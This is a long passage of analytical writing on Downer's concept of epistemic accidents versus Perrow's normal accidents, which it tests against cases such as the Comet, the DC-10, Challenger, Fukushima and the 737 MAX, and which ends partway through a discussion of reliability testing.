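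Innovation should also make normal accidents more likely. Perrow's idea of complexity includes unfamiliar interactions, and people are less familiar with the interactions in a new machine. So a plant full of new technology may be more exposed to both kinds of accident, and investigators cannot tell from its novelty alone which kind has occurred.

### Whether the same accident happens twice

Downer says that if the reactor at Three Mile Island ran unaltered for ten thousand years, the exact combination of faults might never happen again. Some invented figures show why. Suppose that a plant is open to a billion fatal combinations, all equally likely, each with a yearly probability of one in a trillion. The chance of an accident in any year is very close to:

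10⁹ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻³

Suppose a plant has one accident every thousand years on average, and each accident has only a one-in-a-billion chance of repeating the last one. Four hundred such plants would together have about two accidents every five years, but they would have to run for about 93,000 years before there was an even chance that any combination of failures had occurred twice.

An epistemic accident is more likely than a normal accident to recur, because the same false belief affects every aircraft in a fleet. Suppose fifty aircraft of similar age and use have a joint that their maker wrongly thinks is safe, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of losing its roof before it retires. One of them fails and nobody finds out why. The chance that at least one of the other 49 will also fail is 1 − 0.95⁴⁹, or about 92 percent. Downer thinks another aircraft would have failed in the same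 way if Flight 243 had vanished into the Pacific, leaving the cause unknown. The second Comet crash is good evidence for his view.

The calculation for the reactor depends heavily on the assumption that all the combinations are equally likely. If each combination i accounts for a share sᵢ of the total risk, the chance that two successive accidents are the same is:

s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The chance is one in a billion if a billion combinations share the risk equally, but at least one in nine if a single combination accounts for a third of the risk.

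The similar event at Davis-Besse, eighteen months before Three Mile Island, suggests that the risk was very uneven. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow says that three of the four failures at Three Mile Island had happened before. The relief valve was prone to stick, and the operators' training made them likely to cut back the pumps once it did. Because the first event made the second more likely, multiplying their separate probabilities would have greatly underestimated the chance of both.

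Whether one accident repeats another depends on how closely one describes them. Downer could correctly reply that Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island were not exactly alike, since the operators at Davis-Besse found the stuck valve in time. The exact sequence at Three Mile Island, with its faulty polisher and misplaced tag, will probably never recur. But a stuck relief valve followed by operators cutting the flow of water to the core had already occurred at Davis-Besse. Similarly, no airliner has exactly repeated Flight 243, but small cracks at neighbouring rivet holes opened the roof of a Southwest 737 in 2011. A fair comparison of normal and epistemic accidents has to describe both in equal detail.

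Epistemic accidents are more likely than normal accidents to recur, although the difference is not absolute. If engineers are wrong about how a joint behaves, every aircraft with that joint is at risk. In a normal accident, a stuck valve and a misplaced tag might combine at one reactor, but that does not make the same combination likely at another unless the plants share a faulty design or bad training.

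Some of Perrow's own examples of normal accidents recurred, including failures of the cargo door on the DC-10 airliner. Downer replies that Perrow misclassified these failures. The door's latch was a single point of failure, so by Perrow's definitions they were component failure accidents, and Downer counts them as epistemic. His argument that they weren't normal accidents is convincing because the single latch is a reason to exclude them that doesn't depend on their recurrence. Excluding them merely because they recurred would have protected his claim by definition.

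The second half is doubtful. In June 1972 a DC-10's cargo door blew out over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. In March 1974 the door of another DC-10 blew out near Paris, killing all 346 people on board. The Paris crash was not an epistemic accident by Downer's own rule, which excludes accidents caused by mistakes that had already been exposed, because the Ontario accident had revealed the fault in the door.

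Under this rule, epistemic accidents are likely to recur only while their cause is unknown. Once investigators have explained the first accident, a repeat is an ordinary preventable accident.

### What engineers learn

Downer argues that accidents are worth learning from when they can recur. Guarding against the exact sequence of faults in a normal accident achieves little, because that sequence will not happen again. Investigators at Three Mile Island already knew that valves and warning lights could fail, and learned nothing new about them. He therefore thinks every normal accident teaches the same lesson, that improbable combinations of faults will sometimes cause disasters. After Flight 243, by contrast, engineers had to revise what they believed about cracks, tear straps and the life of a fuselage. They could apply this knowledge to every similar aircraft, and maintenance crews now know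 what to look for.

But the nuclear industry learned a great deal from Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its requirements for training operators and had plants improve their control rooms, which now had to show the relief valve's actual position. Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures, which had required operators to work out which accident they were having before they knew what to do. The new procedures started from symptoms such as falling pressure, so operators could keep the core cooled before they understood what had gone wrong.

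Downer could explain the valve instrument as a repair to one weak component. He would have more trouble explaining the emergency procedures, because they help with combinations of faults that have never happened. The lesson may always be the same, that such combinations will occur, but engineers can learn to cope with them better. Downer is right only about the narrower point that engineers can't use one normal accident to predict the next.

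He also says that Three Mile Island did not make engineers rethink how valves and pipes work, which seems correct. But it did expose a more general mistake. Operators treated a high water level in the pressurizer as a sign that the reactor had plenty of water. That is usually a sensible inference, but when the valve at the top of the pressurizer stuck open, the level there could rise while the core was losing water. Many operators had learned the same rule, so the mistake threatened more than one plant. This helps explain why Davis-Besse was so similar and why the industry learned so much from Three Mile Island.

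In these respects Three Mile Island resembles an epistemic accident, although Downer uses it as his standard example of a normal one. He could not simply reclassify it as epistemic, because the memo that circulated at Babcock & Wilcox after Davis-Besse had already exposed the mistake, and the company no longer had good grounds for leaving the operators' instructions unchanged. Nobody passed the warning on to the operators, so they still had good grounds for trusting those instructions. The accident therefore involved a chance combination of faults, a false belief, and a warning that a company failed to act on.

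It makes more sense to apply the table to the causes of an accident than to the accident as a whole, because one accident can have both kinds of cause. A chance combination of failures is unlikely to recur in exactly the same form, but a false belief leaves other machines built on it in danger until someone corrects the belief.

### Accidents of both kinds

An accident can meet both definitions. Perrow's concerns how failures combine, while Downer's concerns why people relied on a false belief. Such a belief can be one of the failures that combine.

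A false belief can also lead engineers to underestimate how likely failures are to occur together, as when a single cause disables both a system and its backup. Perrow would accurately describe this as an unforeseen interaction, and Downer could just as accurately describe it as a mistaken belief that the failures were independent.

The failure of the Large Hadron Collider in 2008 may be a real example. The collider, at the European particle physics laboratory CERN, uses thousands of magnets to steer beams of protons around a tunnel. *Normal Accidents of Expertise*, by the philosopher Stephen Turner (2010), describes the accident, which happened nine days after the collider's launch on 10 September. During a test of the main magnet circuit, a connection between two magnets apparently failed. Investigators thought the connection had been defective but could not be certain, because the accident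 had destroyed it. Safety devices cut the power as intended, but an electric arc quickly burned a hole in the enclosure that held the helium coolant, and several tonnes escaped. Relief valves opened but could not release the gas fast enough. The pressure tore magnets from their supports and filled the tunnel with soot.

Turner considers this a normal accident, with good reason. Engineers had tested the components, but not together in the complete system. The section that failed was the only one of eight they had not tested. A valve had been opening to supply more and more helium, but nobody thought the signal significant at the time. Early on, one source at CERN hoped the machine might be running again within a week, which is the sort of confusion Perrow describes.

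The accident also depended on a false belief about how much pressure the tunnel would have to withstand. In its report, CERN called the actual pressure "beyond design". If the designers had good grounds for their limit, the accident was partly epistemic. It was certainly instructive, since CERN repaired the machine and redesigned its safety systems. A similar fault could have occurred elsewhere in the collider because it had many such connections.

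An investigator can also look for both kinds of cause. Macrae (2021) included structural and epistemic sources of risk in an analysis of the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. These categories may not match Perrow's and Downer's exactly, but the approach seems sensible, because an investigator who had to choose one label would probably overlook the other cause.

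### Turner's normal accidents of expertise

Turner extends Perrow's theory in another direction, from systems that produce things such as electricity and chemicals to systems that produce expert knowledge. He argues that knowledge-producing systems can also have normal accidents, in which several errors interact and the community's usual ways of correcting mistakes don't work.

Turner calls the danger of acting on imperfect knowledge "knowledge risk". Science reduces this risk, but scientists run knowledge risks of their own. In what he calls classical science, they had time to find their errors. Researchers worked fairly independently and could make a reputation by refuting one another. People in neighbouring fields would notice a mistaken result when they tried to use it. Turner thinks this made science a loosely coupled system. Some modern research is more tightly coupled, because it depends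 on large shared instruments or has to produce an answer by a deadline.

His main example is an experiment that the chemist Raymond Davis ran at the bottom of the Homestake gold mine in South Dakota from 1970. Davis wanted to count neutrinos from the sun, particles that hardly ever interact with matter. He filled a huge tank with a dry-cleaning fluid that contained chlorine. When a neutrino struck a chlorine atom, it produced a radioactive form of argon, which he could extract and measure. Over almost 25 years, he found only about a third of the neutrinos that physicists had predicted.

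Davis suspected that the standard model of the sun was wrong, while many physicists suspected that his experiment was. Others proposed that argon was getting stuck in the tank. But Davis had measured correctly, and the model of the sun was sound. Physicists had thought that neutrinos had no mass and could not change type, but neutrinos switch among three types on their way from the sun, and the tank could detect only one. A newer detector settled the question in 2001. Turner says the problem lasted so long because two errors interacted. Physicists were wrong about neutrinos, which also made them wrong about what the tank could detect.

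This is a clever use of Perrow's idea, but Homestake is a strange example of tight coupling, because nothing had to happen quickly and no error spread before people could react. Turner replies that scientists can tighten the coupling themselves. If funders support only research that fits the standard model, the results will seem to justify their decision, and fewer people will look for mistakes. That is a real danger, but it reduces independence rather than the time available to react. The experiment also continued for decades even though its results did not fit the standard model, which Turner admits was unusual.

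The Homestake experiment fits Downer's description better than Perrow's. Physicists had good reasons to think that neutrinos were massless, but this belief led to the same wrong prediction year after year, and correcting it meant changing a basic theory. They had also used the belief to decide what the detector would measure, so for years the experiment could show that something was wrong but not what. Downer describes the same problem when he says that engineers' theories shape their tests, although nobody's safety depended on the neutrino theory.

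Downer and Turner therefore explain different stages of the same process. Turner asks how a community of experts can keep a false belief for so long, while Downer examines what happens when engineers build that belief into a machine. Downer says less about how such beliefs persist, so Turner's idea could help him explain why some well-founded errors last longer than others.

### What changes in Perrow's theory

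Downer wrote in 2019 that he did not want to undermine Perrow's theory and that his idea complements it. This is true for normal accidents, because even if no well-founded belief ever proved false, billions of possible combinations of events would still make some accidents inevitable.

Downer changes Perrow's account of component failure accidents, although he prefers to call this an addition. If he is right, a simple machine with a single critical part may have an accident that its engineers could not reasonably have prevented.

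Almost any normal accident could meet Downer's definition of an epistemic accident, because he allows the false assumption to be implicit. The designers of Three Mile Island, for example, presumably assumed that their safeguards could handle any likely combination of faults. They had reasons to think so, but they were wrong. To keep the two kinds of accident apart, Downer needs to restrict his definition to false beliefs about how particular things behave, and exclude a general confidence that the system will be safe. He seems to intend this when he contrasts a mistaken belief about aluminium with a chance combination of familiar faults.

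Perrow died in 2019 and does not seem to have published a reply to Downer. Downer says that few researchers, when pressed, deny that normal accidents exist. They argue about how common such accidents are, how useful the theory is and what its political effects might be. Andrew Hopkins, for example, thinks the theory's narrow scope is a major limitation. Downer answers that a theory can be right about a small class of accidents without explaining the rest. He could say the same of epistemic accidents, but he would still need to show that there are enough of them to matter.

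Another question is whether evidence could ever count against either theory. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* notes that a record without a normal accident, however long, cannot rule out a future one. This is true, but a claim about how often normal accidents happen is easier to test. In the example of the billion combinations, one plant would have a 96 percent chance of running for forty years without an accident, so a clean record would be only weak evidence against the estimate. Four hundred plants would average sixteen accidents over the same period. If they had none, the estimate would almost certainly be wrong.

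Downer's comparison implies that accidents caused by a false belief should become much rarer once engineers correct it. Explaining a chance combination of faults should hardly change the overall rate of such accidents, unless engineers also make the system simpler or give operators more time. Investigators could test this prediction, which is an advantage over simply saying that accidents of each kind must exist, though accident records might not be detailed enough to separate the two effects.

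Jean-Christophe Le Coze, the safety researcher who edited the book containing Downer's 2019 chapter, reassessed Perrow's work in the 2015 paper *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. Le Coze agrees with critics that Perrow's technological determinism, which explains accidents by the properties of machines rather than by what people and organizations do, is too narrow to account for the social nature of accidents. He still finds the message of Perrow's book compelling, and suggests that a second, less obvious message may be its most valuable contribution.

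The criticism may apply to Downer too, since he describes his theory, like Perrow's, as an "extra-social" explanation of disaster. Limits on knowledge explain why Boeing could be wrong about the 737's skin, but not why Boeing left the skin out of its extra inspections when other manufacturers, who faced the same limits, included it in theirs.

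## Other accidents tested against the definition

Downer's thesis could be right even if Flight 243 is not an example of it, but it still needs support from real accidents in which engineers relied on a well-supported belief that was false. He and others have proposed several. For each one, an investigator can ask which belief was false, what supported it, and who had evidence against it beforehand. Nearly every accident involves a false belief, so whether one fits the definition usually depends on the answer to the last question.

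### The Comet's misleading fatigue test

In May 1952 the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers on a scheduled service. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba while climbing towards 27,000 feet, and all 35 people on board died. Another crashed near Naples on 8 April. A British court of inquiry under Lord Cohen examined both accidents and reported its findings in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955).

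De Havilland designed the Comet to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so the cabin had to hold about 50 percent more pressure than usual. The engineers knew they were going beyond earlier experience. British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ times its working pressure without permanent deformation, but De Havilland tested the Comet's to twice its working pressure.

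The company wrongly believed that a cabin undamaged by this test would not fail from fatigue at the lower pressure of ordinary flights, as did the Air Registration Board, which drew up the British requirements, and other experts. Surviving one high load can show that no part of a cabin will break immediately, but fatigue depends on how much stress the weakest spots carry on every flight. Near the corners of the Comet's windows, that stress was considerably higher than the designers thought.

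By 1951 early failures in the wings of other transport aircraft had alerted designers to fatigue, and de Havilland had tested the Comet's wing for it. In mid-1952 officials began to think that cabins needed similar tests, and in June 1953 the Board proposed a test of 15,000 pressurizations.

De Havilland responded the next month, when no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurized flights. It pressurized the front section of a cabin, already used for strength tests, about 16,000 times. The skin cracked at the corner of a window after 18,000 cycles, including 2,000 from an earlier series. The company concluded that the cabin was safe by an ample margin.

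After the Naples crash, the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, put the cabin of a complete Comet in a tank of water. Its engineers pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights, and bent the wings to imitate gusts. They used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. This Comet had already made 1,230 flights and failed after the equivalent of another 1,830, also at the corner of a window. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900 when they crashed.

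Fatigue life varies a lot, even among structures built to the same drawings. The court accepted that, at high stress, the longest-lived might survive at least nine times as many cycles as the shortest-lived. The three aircraft lasted 900, 1,290 and 3,060 flights. The longest-lived therefore lasted only 3.4 times as long as the shortest-lived, so the differences between them were not unusual. But de Havilland's test section lasted 20 times as long as the Naples aircraft, which is hard to attribute to chance.

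The strength tests had probably made the section more durable. A letter in the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Readers letters* says that the tests relieved the concentrated stress around the windows and other openings. The Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of engineering failures, also attributes the misleading result to high loads, but places them during the fatigue test. According to the court, de Havilland had applied about 30 loads of between one and two times the working pressure before the fatigue test began.

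Some invented figures show how an overload can protect metal. Suppose that the metal at a window corner starts to stretch permanently at a stress of 50 units, and that it carries 40 at working pressure. At twice the working pressure it would have to carry 80, but it stretches instead and carries only about 50. When the pressure drops, the surrounding metal springs back and squeezes the stretched corner, leaving a stress of about:

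50 − 80 = −30

The minus sign means that the corner is now in compression. The next time the cabin reaches working pressure, the stress there rises only to:

40 − 30 = 10

Fatigue cracks grow mainly when metal is in tension, so the corner will last much longer than one that reaches 40 on every flight. Aircraft in service had little of this protection. The Elba Comet was tested at 1⅓ times its working pressure in November 1953, after a repair, but in this example that would leave only about 3 units of compression.

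The Comet fits Downer's definition much better than Flight 243 does. When experts began to doubt the cabin, de Havilland tested it as a careful engineer would, but a precaution the company had taken earlier made the result misleading. The crack at the window corner appeared so late in the test that it looked like evidence for the design, when it was actually evidence against it.

The company was still too confident. If its test section had been the strongest of its kind, a range of nine to one would mean that the weakest cabin might fail after 2,000 flights, which is a small margin for an airliner. Yet neither of the lost aircraft had made 2,000 flights, so even a limit set at that number would not have grounded them. The test section also ended just short of the front wing spar, and the Elba fracture began roughly above that spar, so the test may not have included the part that failed.

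A stronger objection is that somebody could have worked out the effect of the overloads. Manufacturers were already strengthening springs by shot peening, which bombards the surface with small pellets and leaves it in compression. A specialist who knew this might have asked whether the strength tests had done something similar. But the court found that de Havilland had followed what engineers then considered good practice. British rules changed only afterwards, when a July 1956 revision required a fatigue test on a complete cabin not already used for strength tests, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*.

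The cause of the Elba crash was disputed. The Board's chief technical officer, W. Tye, thought it improbable that two aircraft would both fail at around 1,000 flights if about 3,000 was a fair average. But he could not suggest another cause, and he agreed that fatigue was the most probable explanation if investigators had eliminated the others. Another witness blamed the adhesive that attached the cabin's stiffeners to its skin. The court rejected this because the adhesive had worked well in other aircraft and showed no weakness in the Comet in the tank.

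The cause of the Naples crash is less certain because nobody could salvage the wreckage. Hansard (1955), the record of parliamentary debates, reports the minister's statement that the court could give no positive answer about it. Downer is therefore relying on a probable inference when he uses the two crashes to show that epistemic accidents recur. There was also less reason to trust the aircraft by then, because the airline had put the Comet back into service after Elba without knowing why one had broken up. Engineers had modified it only to deal with the causes they could think of.

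### The DC-10's cargo door

Downer classifies the DC-10's cargo door failures, over Ontario in 1972 and near Paris in 1974, as both component failure accidents and epistemic accidents. An accident can be both, because a single part can fail as a result of a mistaken belief that was reasonable to hold. But these failures were epistemic accidents only if the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had good grounds for its mistake, and Downer does not discuss what the company knew.

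*DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia article on the aircraft, explains why an open cargo door was dangerous. The cabin and the hold below it were both pressurized, so the floor between them needed to support only the passengers, crew and seats. If the hold suddenly lost pressure, the air in the cabin would push the floor down, and the aircraft's controls ran through the floor beams. The design therefore depended on the belief that the door would stay shut, or that the floor would hold if the door opened.

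In July 1970, before the DC-10 had carried any passengers, a door blew off an airframe during a pressure test. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* reports that Dan Applegate, director of product engineering at the subcontractor Convair, recalled this event in a memo two weeks after the Ontario accident. He wrote that the door's safety had been progressively degraded, and that the aircraft was inherently liable to fail catastrophically if the hold decompressed, because the floor had no vents to equalize the pressure.

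McDonnell Douglas tried to make the door more reliable. In one bulletin, it told airlines to replace undersized wiring in the motor that closed the door. But better wiring would not keep the floor from collapsing if the door opened for another reason. Applegate had identified this danger about twenty months before the Paris crash.

This is stronger evidence than the warnings before most accidents, because Applegate described how one failure would lead to another, rather than just reporting a fault that looked important later. He based his prediction on two doors that had already come off. The Paris accident therefore doesn't qualify as epistemic, though the Ontario accident might if the company had good reason to think it had fixed the problem found in 1970.

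### Challenger and the meaning of an anomaly

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. NASA had known for years that gas sometimes damaged the rings, but it believed the damage would stay within safe limits. Tests seemed to support this, and every earlier shuttle had come back.

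The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the rings might not seal in the cold. They advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature of any earlier launch, and the forecast was far colder. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice.

Vaughan explained NASA's acceptance of the damaged seals as the normalization of deviance. In a 1991 chapter on Challenger, Trevor Pinch asked instead how social scientists should treat uncertainty about the technology itself. Downer takes up Pinch's demand that they "bite the bullet of technical uncertainty", and thinks Vaughan stays too close to the older tradition of finding warnings and explaining why people missed them.

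Downer offers an alternative reading of Vaughan's evidence, in which the engineers could not yet tell dangerous anomalies from harmless ones. This is plausible for the earlier flights. Even the connection with cold was not obvious, because gas had also leaked past the seals on one of the warmest launches.

It is less plausible for the night before the accident. The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, but they had identified the right component and the right condition, and they had asked for a delay. Downer answers that accounts which blame accidents on unresolved disagreements or ignored doubts misunderstand engineering, since engineers always have some doubts and disagreements. But these doubts differ in how specific they are and how hard they are to act on. Waiting for a warmer day would have been inconvenient for NASA, but it would not have required giving up spaceflight.

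The loss of a second shuttle supports Vaughan. Columbia disintegrated over Texas on 1 February 2003, as Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited*. The failure had begun 81.7 seconds after launch, when a piece of insulating foam struck the wing. NASA had redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, and that joint did not cause another disaster, as Downer's theory would predict. But foam had also come off on earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept that too, so correcting a false belief about seals had not changed how people at NASA treated anomalies.

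The Challenger accident therefore has an epistemic element, which is strongest in the years when nobody knew how to interpret the damage to the seals. By the time of the launch, the people who understood the seals best no longer had good reason to believe the seals would work.

### Fukushima before and after the new evidence

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 sent a tsunami of about 14 metres over the defences of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water disabled most of the plant's emergency power, and three reactors melted down. Downer traces the accident to a mistake about how large an earthquake, and therefore how large a tsunami, could occur off that coast. Regulators did not discover the error because they assessed the sea defences with models that contained the same assumption.

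Engineers designed the plant in the 1960s and planned for a tsunami of about 3 metres, based on one that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. Geologists' understanding of how large earthquakes happen was still changing rapidly, and that coast had no long record of measurements. The engineers had respectable grounds for their figure, although one recent tsunami is weak evidence of how large a tsunami can be.

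Downer goes too far when he says that no engineering analysis at the time could have identified how the plant would fail. An engineer could have asked what would happen if water got in from any source, even if nobody could have predicted a 14-metre wave. Many of the emergency generators and electrical panels were in basements. Moving some of them uphill would have helped, and it required no advance in seismology.

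The belief also lost much of its support during the plant's life. Researchers found sand on the coast to the north that a huge tsunami had carried far inland in 869. In 2002 a Japanese government committee concluded that a major tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off the coast, including the part opposite Fukushima. The plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated in 2008 that such an earthquake might produce a wave of more than 15 metres at the site. It asked for further study instead of building new defences.

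Downer concedes that the plant may have fallen behind the science, citing a 2011 article by Nöggerath, Geller and Gusiakov, *Fukushima*. He adds that this weakens his case only if operators have to rebuild their plants whenever a contested science changes. New studies often disagree, and no company could rebuild after each one. But TEPCO had its own estimate for its own plant, and it could have protected the generators for far less than rebuilding would have cost.

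The design was a fairly good example of an epistemic error, at least about the size of the wave, but the decision to keep relying on that design was not, because by 2011 the company had known for three years that its belief might be badly wrong.

### Waterfall and the claim about public inquiries

On 31 January 2003 a passenger train derailed on a curve near Waterfall, south of Sydney, after its driver had a heart attack. He and six passengers died. The train had a deadman's pedal, which should apply the brakes if the driver collapses and his foot no longer holds it in position, but it did not stop the train.

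Kenny (2014), in *Blaming Deadmen*, uses the accident and its public inquiry to extend Downer's argument. She says that inquiries generally assume people could have discovered the facts about a machine. They therefore tend to blame a technical malfunction, an organizational failure, or both, and often overlook the limits of knowledge as a cause. She argues that people would learn more from accidents if they recognized such causes.

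The most likely candidate for an epistemic error is the belief that an unconscious driver would release the pedal. The inquiry found that the weight of a driver's legs could hold the pedal in position, and it heard evidence that railway staff had known of this weakness for years. If they had, the accident is a poor example of an unavoidable mistake. A test with people of different weights would have been simple, and the railway already had reason to run one.

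Kenny could still be right about inquiries even if Waterfall is a weak example. She claims that inquiries usually look for technical or organizational causes, and that this makes them miss epistemic ones. One accident can illustrate that pattern but can't show how common it is.

The Comet inquiry is a clear counterexample. Lord Cohen's court identified the false belief, recorded that other experts had shared it, and explained how the company's tests had strengthened it. Without drawing on sociology, the court also noted de Havilland's view that every test is to some extent a compromise, because a laboratory cannot fully reproduce service conditions. This is almost exactly the problem Downer describes.

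In *An Accident of History*, the historian of science Galison argues that American accident reports trace causes outward through people, equipment, training and regulations, yet are also meant to identify a single decisive act or part. They shift in a similar way between human and technical causes.

His first example is Air Florida Flight 90, which crashed into a bridge in Washington in January 1982. Ice had blocked a pressure probe, so the main gauge for engine thrust read 2.04 when the true figure was 1.70. The investigators confirmed this by taping over the probe on a similar aircraft. They also traced the ice on the wings to the de-icing equipment, where a non-standard nozzle had produced a mixture with 18 percent glycol instead of 30.

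The crew had a false belief about their engines, and the main instrument supported it. But the other engine gauges did not, and the first officer said several times during the takeoff run that something was wrong. The investigators easily found both the false belief and the evidence against it. They still had to name a probable cause, which leaves little room to discuss how reasonable a belief was.

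Inquiries therefore seem able to find epistemic causes, but their reports may not emphasize them much. Testing Kenny's claim properly would require reading a large sample of reports and counting how often investigators described a false belief and how often they asked whether people had good grounds for it.

### The 737 MAX and the missing bolts

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. (The Downer article dates both disasters to 2019.) In each case a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

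Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem as a runaway stabilizer, an emergency they had trained for, and counteract it within about four seconds. This assumption had some support, since regulators had long accepted similar reaction times and Boeing had tried out the effects of MCAS in a simulator.

But the NTSB found in 2019 that these simulator tests had not reproduced a sensor failure. In a real one, the pilots would face several other warnings at once, which might hide the cause. Boeing had left an important factor out of its test, as Downer says engineers sometimes must. This factor was easy to think of, though, because a faulty sensor was the most obvious reason for MCAS to operate by mistake.

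There was also direct evidence against the assumption. According to a US House of Representatives committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about fifteen more over its lifetime if nobody corrected the fault. Boeing and the FAA sent pilots a reminder of the emergency procedure and kept the aircraft flying while Boeing worked on the software.

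Downer is therefore right to attribute the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings. Even if it was reasonable to believe that pilots generally respond quickly, it was unreasonable to rely on that belief to protect an aircraft from the failure of one sensor, especially after one crew had already failed to save their aircraft.

The door plug that came off another 737 MAX in January 2024 is a simpler case. Downer wrote when the evidence was still preliminary, but the NTSB later confirmed that the plug had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to secure it. Workers had opened it so that others could repair nearby rivets, and nobody had recorded the work. The seats beside the opening happened to be empty, and everyone survived.

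An inspector who found no record that anyone had opened the plug would have had little reason to suspect that the bolts were missing. One person's reasonable false belief doesn't make the failure epistemic, though, because some of Boeing's workers knew that the plug had been open, and the others would have learned it from a proper record. The definition has to concern what an organization could have known by sharing its information competently. Otherwise, almost any failure of communication would qualify.

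### What separates the strong cases from the weak ones

The case of SDF20, the modified soil bacterium that killed wheat in the Oregon experiment, is at most a disputed near miss. It cannot be an epistemic accident because no accident happened. Downer points out that the US Environmental Protection Agency's standard tests rested on assumptions that suited chemicals better than living organisms. In the manuscript of his chapter, he also assumes that the agency learned from the episode, but admits he had not checked whether it changed its tests.

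| Case | False belief | Evidence against it beforehand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, Elba | A cabin that survived twice its working pressure would not fail from fatigue | A window corner cracked, but only after 18,000 cycles | Strong |
| Comet, Naples | Probably the same | Another Comet had broken up for unknown reasons | Fairly strong, but the cause is unconfirmed |
| DC-10, Paris | The door would stay shut, or the floor would hold | Two doors had come off, and Applegate had warned of the danger | Not epistemic |
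| Challenger | Damage to the seals would stay within safe limits | Engineers advised against a cold launch | Partly epistemic in earlier years, weak by the launch |
| Fukushima | No tsunami would be much higher than the defences | TEPCO's own estimate in 2008 | Fairly strong for the original design, weak by 2011 |
| Waterfall | An unconscious driver would release the pedal | Staff reportedly knew that his legs could hold it | Weak |
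| 737 MAX | Pilots would respond within seconds | A slow response in a simulator, then the first crash | Weak |
| SDF20 | Tests in sterile soil were enough | The Oregon experiment | No accident |
| Door plug | The bolts were in place | Some workers knew that the plug had been open | Not epistemic |

The Elba crash is the strongest case because de Havilland took a specific doubt seriously, tested it, and got a reassuring answer. In most of the weaker cases, somebody inside or close to the organization had evidence that the belief was false, and others did not act on it. Flight 243 is in between because Boeing knew the joints were bad but had tests suggesting the skin would fail safely.

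Whether it is reasonable to dismiss a vague worry also depends on how hard it would be to act on it. Dismissing it may be reasonable if the only remedy is to give up the technology. It is harder to defend when people could wait for warmer weather or move a generator uphill, because engineers don't need to know that a belief is false to take such easy precautions.

Whether an accident counts as epistemic can also depend on when it happens, because a belief that was well founded when engineers designed a machine may no longer be well founded thirty years later. This is particularly important for reactors and aircraft, which stay in service for decades. An epistemic mistake in the original design does not excuse an operator who ignores what others have learned since.

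The cases give some support to Downer's idea that epistemic accidents are more likely in innovative systems. The Comet flew higher than other airliners and held more pressure, and its designers knew they had little experience to guide them. But not every accident in an innovative system is epistemic. The DC-10 and the 737 MAX also had new features, and their failures were much more avoidable than the Comet's.

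These cases do not, however, support Downer's claim that jetliner failures caused by the manufacturer are almost always epistemic. Of the three airliner types in the table, only the Comet clearly fits. Famous accidents are not a fair sample, though, because investigators search them unusually hard for warnings, and many lesser failures may fit better.

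## Very high reliability: what tests can show and what service experience adds

Undiscovered design faults hardly ever bring down modern airliners, even though a careful test badly misled de Havilland. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, treats this as a puzzle that his own theory has to explain. Because of the problem of relevance, tests and calculations cannot establish that a new jetliner is as reliable as regulators require, yet jetliners in service turn out to be about that reliable.

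The FAA expects each safety-critical system on an airliner to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain the need for such a strict target in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flew for 30 years, a system that only just met the target would have about a one-in-ten chance of causing at least one catastrophe. An airliner has many such systems, so a much looser target would mean regular crashes. In practice, crashes are very rare. Downer cites a 1998 estimate that someone who took a random flight every day would have to continue for 19,000 years to have an even chance of dying in one.

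### Three billion hours without a failure

Some algebra shows why nobody can confirm the FAA's figure by testing. Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). An engineer who wants 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below r needs a test so long that a system failing at rate r would get through it only 5 percent of the time:

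e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

For a failure rate of one in a billion hours, T is about three billion hours, or roughly 342,000 years of testing on one unit. A thousand units tested at the same time would still need 342 years. These figures assume that nothing fails. If there is one failure, the engineer needs about 4.7 billion hours for the same confidence.

Downer gives a shorter time, 114,000 years, which is a billion hours. But a billion hours without a failure would give only 63 percent confidence that the system met the target.

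The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the classic case against such testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait over 1.1 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

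Using more copies for less time can also miss failures caused by aging, which the formula does not account for because it assumes a constant failure rate. Three million new aircraft flying 1,000 hours each would accumulate three billion hours in a few months, but none would be old enough to have the fatigue cracks and corrosion that destroyed the roof of Flight 243.

Littlewood and Strigini, who specialize in software reliability, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They imagined an observer with no prior opinion about a program, who watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The observer should then put the chance that it survives another t hours at:

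t₀ / (t₀ + t)

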